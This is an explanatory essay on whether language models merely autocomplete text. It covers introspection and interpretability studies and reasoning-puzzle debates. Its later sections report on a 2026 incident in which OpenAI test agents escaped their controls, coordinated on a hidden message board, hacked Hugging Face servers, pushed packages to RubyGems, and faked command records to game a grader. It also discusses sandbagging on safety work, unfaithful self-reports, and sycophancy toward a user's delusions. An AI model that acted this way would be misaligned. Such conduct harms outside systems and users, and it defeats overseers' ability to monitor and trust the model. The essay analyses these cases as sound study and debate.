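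Claude then gave a false account of its method. Asked how it got 95, it said it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the one and added the tens. People explain addition this way, and Claude had presumably learned the explanation from their writing, but in training it had developed a different method for doing the sum. The sceptics were right that the system was imitating what people write, at least when it answered this question.

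### Can a model report its own activity?

If models can misdescribe their own arithmetic, their statements about themselves may all be imitation. Asking them can't settle the matter, because their training data contains countless descriptions of people's thoughts that they could imitate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a test in which researchers put something that appears nowhere in the text into a model's internal activity, then ask the model about it.

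Lindsey recorded Claude's activity when someone asked it about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words. The remainder served as a rough internal marker for bread. Lindsey then told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one, adding the marker to its activity on only some trials. A trial counted as a success if Claude said it detected something before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. Claude had to report the detection first because it could otherwise have noticed that it kept talking about bread.

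Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey made the injection at the best layer and strength. Across 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial Claude models claimed to detect one. The injection might have made Claude more likely to say yes to any question, so Lindsey also tested it with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Claude's answers didn't change.

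The failures were sometimes comic. With "ocean" injected, Claude denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections produced nonsense.

In a separate experiment, Lindsey made it look as though Claude had answered a question with an irrelevant word, again "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the marker for bread to Claude's activity from before the answer, Claude accepted the word as its own. The text was the same both times, so Claude must have used its earlier activity to judge whether it had intended the word.

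Several groups have since repeated the injection experiment on models they could download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), from the University of Texas, used 821 words and two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when nothing had been injected.

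Naming the word was much harder. Qwen named it in at most 13.9% of trials, and about three quarters of its wrong answers were "apple". If the models could read what was in their activity, their wrong answers should have been related to the injected word. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then largely guess what it was.

They also found that under injection, Qwen sometimes agreed that it could feel its hands, or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, which is a reason for caution about its reports of injections. At the most reliable layers, it gave such answers less often than it reported an injection, and this difference is the best evidence that it was detecting something. Smaller models may not be detecting anything. When *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked them whether people can breathe underwater without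 equipment, injections pushed them towards yes as strongly as when it asked them about an injection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), whose contributors include Anthropic researchers, looked for the cause in open models. In Google's Gemma 3, some features respond to a wide range of disturbances in the model's activity and suppress other features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". There is therefore at least one step between the disturbance and the answer "yes", and the researchers could change how often the model answered "yes" by intervening on those features.

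The same study found that this ability does not come from pretraining. After pretraining alone, Gemma's answers reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The researchers then followed an open model called OLMo through its later training. Supervised fine-tuning, which still trains a model to predict text, didn't help. The ability appeared only after training on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and even then detections were only about 10 percentage points more common than false alarms.

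These experiments mainly contradict the version of the claim that says a model has no internal structure beyond word statistics. A model that only repeated what people write about their thoughts could not detect when a researcher had disturbed its activity. The result does not bear on consciousness, which Lindsey expressly set aside, and it gives no reason to trust what a chatbot says about its feelings. Even at the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 failed on about 80% of trials.

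### The newest models

Most of these studies examined models that companies have since replaced. Anthropic has continued the work on its own models, and in July 2026 it reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on, control and reason with. A much larger amount of automatic processing goes on underneath, according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. That would fit the earlier experiments if addition is part of the automatic processing, because Claude could then add numbers without being able to say how.

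Planning became stronger with size in the open models, so the much larger systems that companies now sell probably plan at least as well. Outsiders can't verify this because they can ask a closed model questions and measure its answers, but they can't edit its internal activity. Legislators who want to know what happens inside the most capable models have to rely on what developers choose to publish, unless the law gives independent researchers access.

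## Evidence of shortcuts, and the limits of interpretability

The best scientific evidence for the autocomplete claim comes from models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. A model may learn a shortcut, a rule that works in familiar cases but fails when the task changes. Several of the best-known experiments date from 2024 and 2025. They tested small networks trained for a single task or chatbots that companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence of what training can produce than of what current systems can do.

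### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the GPT-2 design to give taxi directions in Manhattan. They took pickup and drop-off points from real rides and wrote the routes between them as lists of turns, such as "north, north-west, east". The training data included no map. One network learned from the shortest routes and another from random ones.

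The first network seemed to perform very well. Given a start and destination it had not seen paired in training, it produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues used a variant of Connect Four to explain why a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet it almost always makes a legal move because columns are rarely full.

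They therefore tested whether the taxi networks accept the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same onward routes are possible in both cases, so a network with a correct map should score 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

The researchers also drew the street map implied by the directions from the network trained on random routes. The map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips did not seem to explain the flaws in the network's map.

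Detours reduced performance the most. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10% of the turns, it fell to 8%.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). They changed the network's record of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination. The network then usually chose the correct turn for the new position, so it was using the map.

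Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the network's mistakes to losing track of its position. The network packs its records of more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activity, so when the signal for the true position is weak, a signal for the wrong intersection can override it. This was most common late in long journeys when the destination was still far away, a situation the network had rarely encountered in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the network's success rate with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

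| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the current intersection (2024) | 91% | 99% |
| Same continuations after equivalent routes (2024) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours (2024) | 8% | 100% |
| Intersections that researchers could read with at least 90% accuracy (2026) | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position worked more than half the time (2026) | 14.9% | 94.0% |

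The 2024 conclusion was therefore wrong about the network trained on wandering routes and largely right about the one trained on shortest routes. Both learned by next-token prediction, so the training objective alone does not explain the difference. A network trained only on efficient routes can do well without learning most of the streets, while one trained on wandering routes benefits more from learning them. Even the shortest-route network had learned a usable estimate of the direction to its destination, which is part of what a navigator needs.

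### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, but he could not explain why. Isaac Newton later explained it with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's law.

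They trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it further to predict the force elsewhere. According to Newton, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

A network that already used gravity to predict orbits should have done this easily, but the tested network's answers were poor. The formula that best summarised them differed in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

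The same researchers tested networks trained on Othello. When they trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its faulty board frequently matched those on the real one. This qualifies the earlier evidence that such networks have a working model of the board. A network may track the board well enough to predict the next move and still fail to reuse that knowledge for a new task.

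Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of the orbit failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words. The network never learned precisely which bins were close together, so it lacked the reliable distances needed to calculate gravity.

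Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each could use. When a network could use 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it could use only two, they could read the force almost perfectly, and the dimensions less well. The first network had learned something like Kepler's description and the second something like Newton's. The Kepler-like network also predicted distant positions better, so training for accuracy would not necessarily favour Newton's deeper law.

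Failing to find Newton's law therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned only a list of past positions. However, Liu and colleagues used probes and did not edit the networks' activity, so their evidence for what the networks contained is stronger than their evidence for how the networks made predictions.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and concluded that the models solved arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", or partial rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Together, these rules make 158 the most likely answer, though none of them finds it alone.

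The researchers identified the parts of the smaller Llama 3 model that mattered most for arithmetic. For each of the four operations, they selected 3,200 important neurons and matched 91% of them to a type of rule that a person could recognise. They then switched off the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy, which had been about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on others.

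These models had not memorised every answer, since there are about half a million ways to add two whole numbers without going over 1,000, far more than the neurons involved. Nor had they learned the column addition taught in schools, which works for numbers of any length. They used a collection of partial rules, which can fail without warning. The smaller Llama 3 made mistakes even on sums up to 1,000, usually because the relevant neurons did too little to favour the right answer.

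Anthropic's later study of how Claude adds numbers found a similarly piecemeal method. Sceptics can cite both studies as evidence that models lack a general method. Their opponents can reply that combining partial results to reach a new answer is calculation rather than retrieval of a stored sentence.

Nikankin and colleagues tested models that had to answer immediately. Reasoning systems can write out a sum digit by digit, and agents can use a calculator. The findings therefore show how a model produces a quick answer but do not establish a limit on the arithmetic it can do.

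### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning systems on four types of puzzle that could be made harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

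Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. For the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at about seven or eight disks. The systems also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the full solution method made almost no difference.

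Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so models had probably seen fewer of them in training. This is some of the stronger evidence for the autocomplete claim, because a system that reasoned only from the rules should not depend so much on how familiar a puzzle is.

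The title of *The Illusion of Thinking* made the paper easy to use in public arguments. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), the *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it, and critics cited it as proof that reasoning systems were stochastic parrots. But the paper itself described puzzles as a "narrow slice" of reasoning tasks and found that writing out steps helped with puzzles of medium difficulty.

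Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three people, but Apple had counted these puzzles as failures by the models.

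Lawsen also argued, less convincingly, that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write out. Eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens at about ten tokens a move, and most of the models could write 64,000. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, they had room for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen then suggested that models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one model's output about stopping "to avoid making this too long". But many of the failures were wrong moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40.

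In the most interesting test, Lawsen asked models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They usually succeeded, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. A model could have learned such a program from a textbook, so this is limited evidence of reasoning. But the result shows that someone who needed the puzzle solved could get the answer from these models.

The revised Apple paper dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Its main results still held, because most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

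### Mistakes that add up

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but the model still struggled at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and sometimes moved disks back and forth indefinitely. Gemini did much better on River Crossing. It solved the three-pair version that earlier models had failed to solve, and with a boat for four it reliably moved 100 pairs. Four or five pairs with a boat for three remained difficult, so the puzzle's difficulty did not come from the number of moves.

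Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested systems including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine types of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). Accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. They reasoned that accuracy would decline gradually if a system had a real method, but collapse suddenly if it matched patterns.

Their own arithmetic makes that test unreliable. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it solves the whole puzzle with probability *p* raised to the number of moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a model that is right 99% of the time at every step will seem to collapse:

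| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A person who understood the puzzle perfectly might do no better without a board to look at.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) developed this idea in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, using about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks. The simple formula did not fit their data, apparently because errors within one answer are related. A second formula, in which small inaccuracies build up as the task gets longer, fitted most cases well but failed completely in one. They offer this second formula as an alternative to the view that reasoning collapses.

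Accumulating errors can't explain everything, since few can build up in an 11-move puzzle. Familiarity is a better explanation for that case. In long puzzles, however, the errors seem to be correctable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the work into small pieces and completes the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The models that produced long mathematical proofs in the autumn of 2026 also had software to catch their errors.

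Newer models have already replaced GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so the 2026 puzzle results don't establish a limit on what current systems can do. They are still a reason to worry about agents that carry out long tasks without a check on each step.

### What interpretability methods can miss

A probe could read a taxi's position from the activity of the network trained on shortest routes, yet that network could not handle detours. In their orbit study, Vafa and colleagues pointed out that a model's activity may contain several descriptions of the same situation, and a probe can't show which one the model uses. Interventions provide better evidence, but they test only the uses researchers think to check.

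Methods that simplify a model leave out some of what it does. The parts of Llama 3 that Nikankin and colleagues identified accounted for 96% of its performance on arithmetic, but they looked only at problems the model answered correctly. Anthropic's substitute for part of Claude missed most of what the model was doing. If a model behaves dangerously once in 10,000 conversations, the cause could easily lie in what the simplified version omits.

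Researchers also tend to publish their clearest examples, which may not be typical. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledged the related bias of sorting neurons into categories that make sense to people, when a model may divide up the problem in ways nobody has named.

Claude's false account of its own addition shows that asking a model how it reached an answer can't replace examining its internal workings. Reasoning systems write far more about how they reach their answers, but this account can also be incomplete. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. For the same reason, a model's statement that it stopped a puzzle to save space is weak evidence that it could have finished.

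Behavioral tests have limits too. In 2024, the taxi network's bad directions suggested that it had no internal map. Beckmann and colleagues could correct that impression only by examining the network's internals.

### What the mixture means for lawmakers

A language model can use both shortcuts and internal models, and how much it relies on each depends on the task and its training data. The claim that all language models are "just" autocomplete is true only if they rely only on shortcuts, but some networks demonstrably use an internal map or game board.

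Sceptics are still right that a model can pass every test that resembles its training and fail when conditions change, so a company's test scores may not predict how well the model works for its customers. Regulators can test for this by changing the conditions themselves. For a medical chatbot, they could describe the same patient in different words, add an irrelevant detail, or choose a rare combination of symptoms.

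The same evidence counts against relying on interpretability to certify that a model is safe. Beckmann and colleagues could compare the map inside the network with a complete map of Manhattan, but nobody has a complete list of the goals or plans a chatbot might have. Liu and colleagues note that researchers using probes must know in advance what to look for. Finding an accurate internal model doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The taxi network with the nearly perfect map still made an illegal move on 8.5% of its test journeys.

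Interpretability is therefore more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. If researchers found that a model contained a plan to deceive users and showed that the plan affected its answers, a regulator would have good reason to block its release. If they found no such plan, the model might be harmless, or they might have looked for the wrong thing.

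## Does a system need understanding to be dangerous?

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Many news reports said the agents had "gone rogue". Critics replied that language models can't rebel against anyone because they only predict text, but the agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers whether or not the critics were right.

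The argument conflates understanding, consciousness, goals, and behaviour that reliably produces effects. Understanding has at least two meanings. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define it as recovering what a speaker intends from what the speaker says. A weaker definition is having an accurate internal representation of a situation and using it to work out new answers. Consciousness means having experiences, such as pain. In the sense relevant to risk, a system has a goal if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same result when something blocks the old ones. Some behaviour has reliable effects without any of these, such as a flu virus spreading through a city.

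The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* compares the break-in to Goethe's 1797 poem, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. When he chops it in half, the halves become two brooms that fetch water twice as fast. The broom has a goal in the limited sense, because it keeps fetching water despite his attempts to stop it. It floods the room because it doesn't understand why anyone wants the water.

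Different harms require a system to have different properties. A chatbot can tell a patient to take the wrong dose without having any goal. When someone uses a model to help build a weapon, that person supplies the goal, and the model only has to give advice that works. An agent that breaks into computers has to keep trying when its first attempts fail. A system that hid a plan from its developers for months would need a lasting goal and a fairly accurate picture of what the developers can see. None of these harms requires consciousness, which matters mainly for how people should treat a system.

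### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. To measure what its models could do, the company left out many of the safeguards in its public products. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck found ways around the controls and set up a message board to leave notes for one another. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among those 198.

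The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. Tens of thousands of agents had been running, and about 1,200 used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had assumed one or two agents were responsible.

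The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its models had carried it out.

The attack was also pointless. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, and they could have handed it in, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they had found it. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check this. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about the grader so that they could fool it.

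In this case the agents were more dangerous because they misunderstood their situation. If they had understood it better, they would have had no reason to attack anyone. But they were competent at breaking into computers. They can't have been stringing together plausible words at random, because a plausible-looking command still fails if it's wrong, and some of the flaws they used were previously unknown.

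The agents' written reasoning also contained moral judgements. A few agents called the attack unethical and left. METR found that others recognised it as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. In OpenAI's account, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the post as permission. These moral judgements may express an understanding of ethics or only imitate people who have one, but in most of the agents they did not change what happened next.

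### What investigators still don't know

METR's figures are estimates. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read most of them. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential details, although METR wrote that its report notes any important removals. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

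Accounts of the attackers' motive differ. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that they carried out about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days to steal test solutions. METR, which later read the agents' messages, thought learning how the grader worked had mattered more. OpenAI's account mentions both aims.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents too, and in September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also targeted RubyGems, a widely used store of program code. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), a column for The Nation, reported that outside researchers had found about 2,000 malicious packages and attempts to steal credentials there. OpenAI called its agents' actions "benign". Investigators could settle that disagreement by examining the packages, without having to determine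 whether the agents understood what they had uploaded.

### Loss of control or poor security?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave the most alarming reading, writing in a post Futrelle quotes that compared with earlier hacks, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra also feared that later groups of agents would hide their actions better, or that companies would cover up the problem, so there might not be another warning this clear.

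Cotra's figure describes how closely the incident resembled a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. The best support for the figure is how the agents helped one another. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. Others stopped working on their tasks and collected access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had assigned them those aims, so their behavior is much closer to what Stuart Russell feared than Sydney's declarations of love were.

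But the aims grew out of a task OpenAI had set. The company believes its agents learned to cooperate from training in which they were meant to work in teams. Many of the agents that took on the risky experiments had little to lose because they had little time left on their own task. The group never found a general way to fool the grader, and its activity fell sharply when a large batch of agents stopped running on 12 July.

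Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender published "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype" in MIT Technology Review on 22 September. The Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), argues that the break-in simply resulted from poor security and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the maker to its product. The introduction to the Turkish translation, Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), adds that such language helps companies market their products as superhuman.

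The evidence of poor security is strong. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, put together a timeline, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, and did not shut it down.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
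- On 5 July another alarm revealed a serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The company made partial repairs and restarted the tests two days later.
- On 29 July, 64 days after the first sign, OpenAI found a last copy of a model still running.

In late July, Perrigo (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that the break-in at Hugging Face had happened without OpenAI employees' direction and, for several days, without their awareness. That is true of the attack itself, but more than six weeks earlier some employees had seen the behaviour that led to it.

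*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had also complained to executives about inadequate monitoring of the tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time.

OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In a later experiment, giving a model the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced its tendency to attack the company's systems by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI calculated these figures about its own safeguards after it knew what to look for, but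 they support the criticism.

Better security would have kept the agents in, but weak security doesn't explain why they tried to get out. Nobody programmed them to attack Hugging Face, so Marcus can't be literally right that the "so-called rogue agents" do what people programmed them to do. More accurately, they did what training had rewarded. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. A system doesn't have to rebel to pose this danger, which Russell illustrated with King Midas.

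Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan took a position between the two camps. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they called the incidents "primarily a security story", said companies should be liable for what their agents do, and wrote that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they rejected the view, common among security specialists, that companies only need to apply old precautions to a new kind of software. They think controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, and that extra money would do more good spent on that problem than on efforts to give agents the right goals.

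They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before release, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks such as hacking. The first mistake matters most because their case against restricting models relied on organisations being careful. They still thought the incidents supported their prediction that misbehaviour would become public while agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding. Cotra had also noticed this clumsiness but feared it wouldn't last.

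### Facts, words and blame

Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, made the autocomplete claim directly in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026). Sinha described a language model as a "probabilistic text-prediction engine" that has no concept of truth and performs the same operation whether its statement is right or wrong. Sinha also objected to calling the incidents "sandbox breakouts" or "rogue agency". Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* extended the parrot image to the whole group of agents, calling them "stochastic flocks".

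Sinha's point about truth applies best to a chatbot that answers from memory, because it may get no feedback when it is wrong. The agents at Hugging Face got feedback constantly. Each command they tried may have been a prediction, but whether it worked depended on the server. When one failed, the error message became part of the text they worked from, and they tried something else.

Sinha agrees that the agents got past barriers, used leaked credentials and tampered with records, so the dispute over "rogue" is mostly about words. But Futrelle's phrase "attempts at a cover-up" suggests that the agents were hiding from people, which is a factual claim. METR found faked records of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests. Wherever the agents gave a reason for wanting to tamper with records, it was to fool the automated grader, which is worrying but different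 from plotting against OpenAI's staff.

| Question | Who disagrees | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents harm RubyGems? | Outside researchers and OpenAI | Facts |
| Could known precautions have prevented the break-in? | Hardly anyone | Little is in dispute |
| Will precautions keep up with more capable agents? | Cotra is more worried than Kapoor and Narayanan | The future |
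| Did the agents "go rogue"? | Sinha, Gebru and Bender object to the phrase | Words |
| Should investigators begin with the model or with management? | Nguyen and colleagues want them to begin with management | Blame |

Besides discussing blame, Nguyen and colleagues write that nothing suggests the agents "could not be controlled". That seems right for the tests in July, but it doesn't settle whether the same measures would control a more capable system. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt they would unless companies invest more.

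The choice of words could also matter in court. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if done "knowingly". OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. If a program can't know anything either, a prosecutor might have nobody to charge, although Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for carelessness.

### Agents that cannot question their instructions

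Some people who deny that the agents understood anything think this lack of understanding makes them dangerous. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026), Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science at Oxford, call language models "plot extenders". They argue that a model continues whatever story its context has begun. When a plan keeps failing, the model treats each failure as one more obstacle in the story, whereas a person can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense.

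This describes much of what happened at Hugging Face. Agents given impossible tasks rarely gave up, and some took more risks as they spent more effort on reasoning. A sensible employee would have reported that the task was broken. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising such tasks and asking for help or stopping.

Archer and Suhendra also argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. They say it requires a system of enormous general intelligence that can't see when carrying out a command literally has become absurd. But a system can see that something is wrong and still do it, just as burglars usually know that burglary is illegal. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then took part.

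The agents that walked away are a problem for the theory, since they seem to have questioned the plan. Archer and Suhendra could reply that those agents were continuing a different story, about somebody who refuses. But if the theory can explain both refusing and joining in, it doesn't help predict which an agent will do. Their practical conclusion still holds, though. If a system may not notice that its instructions have stopped making sense, a person has to be able to notice in time and stop it.

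### Poor work on safety research

A model can also do harm by performing below its ability. Suppose a laboratory relies on a model to build its safety tests, and the model produces poor tests without flagging them. The model may have an aim that it conceals, or it may have learned from human writing how people with misgivings behave, including how they quietly do poor work. The tests would be equally poor in both cases.

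The right fix would depend on the cause. If the model was imitating a reluctant employee, training it on more examples of people who object openly might be enough. If it had a concealed aim, the same training might only teach it to conceal the aim better. An open refusal would be much less dangerous than silence, since people who know a model has refused can do the work another way.

### Agreeing with a delusion

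Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the radio is sending him coded messages and asks what today's message means. The most natural continuation is to accept his premise and offer an interpretation. If the people who rate answers in training prefer ones that agree with them, reinforcement learning will strengthen the chatbot's tendency to accept a user's premise.

The octopus in Bender and Koller's story behaved in much the same way when it answered a plan for a coconut catapult with "Cool idea, great job!" Little depended on the catapult, so the empty reply did no great harm to A, who had sent the plan. But the same reply could seem to confirm the fears of a man who is losing touch with reality. He supplies all the meaning himself, so the conversation can make him worse even if the system doesn't understand him.

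Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Among other things, their complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, according to the Tech Policy Press article "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI". OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for users of different ages, and the courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

For this kind of harm, a lack of understanding makes a system more dangerous. A friend would notice that the man was ill, even if he had never mentioned illness. A developer can train a chatbot to recognise common signs of delusion, but it may miss an unfamiliar case. Gary Marcus warned senators of the same problem with harmful content in general. To protect the man, the chatbot would have to act in his interest as well as understand him, since a con artist may also understand a victim very well.

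### When "it does not understand" changes the danger

If someone says that a model doesn't understand, the effect on a sensible estimate of the danger depends on what could go wrong.

| What could go wrong | Effect of a lack of understanding on the danger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a delusion | Raises it | The system may not notice that the user is ill |
| A person gets help with a weapon | Lowers it only if the advice is wrong | The person supplies the goal and can check some of the steps |
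| Agents break into computers during a task | Leaves it unchanged or raises it | They have already shown the ability, and may miss that the task is absurd |
| A model quietly does poor safety work | Leaves it unchanged | The work is equally bad whatever the cause |
| A system hides a long-term plan from its developers | Lowers it | It would need an accurate picture of what they can see |

In most of these cases, testing what a system does is more useful than deciding whether it understands. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the July attack the first publicly known case in which a system of AI agents had designed and carried out such an intrusion by itself. The attack rules out an argument that someone might reasonably have made before it, that a text predictor would be too confused to carry out an intrusion of this kind.

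A lack of understanding is most reassuring about the last case, and the events of July give this some support. The agents misjudged how OpenAI would grade them and left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. But they were wrong about the grader because they had studied the published version, and OpenAI was using a different one. An agent that found the right version would not have made that mistake, even if it was only predicting text.

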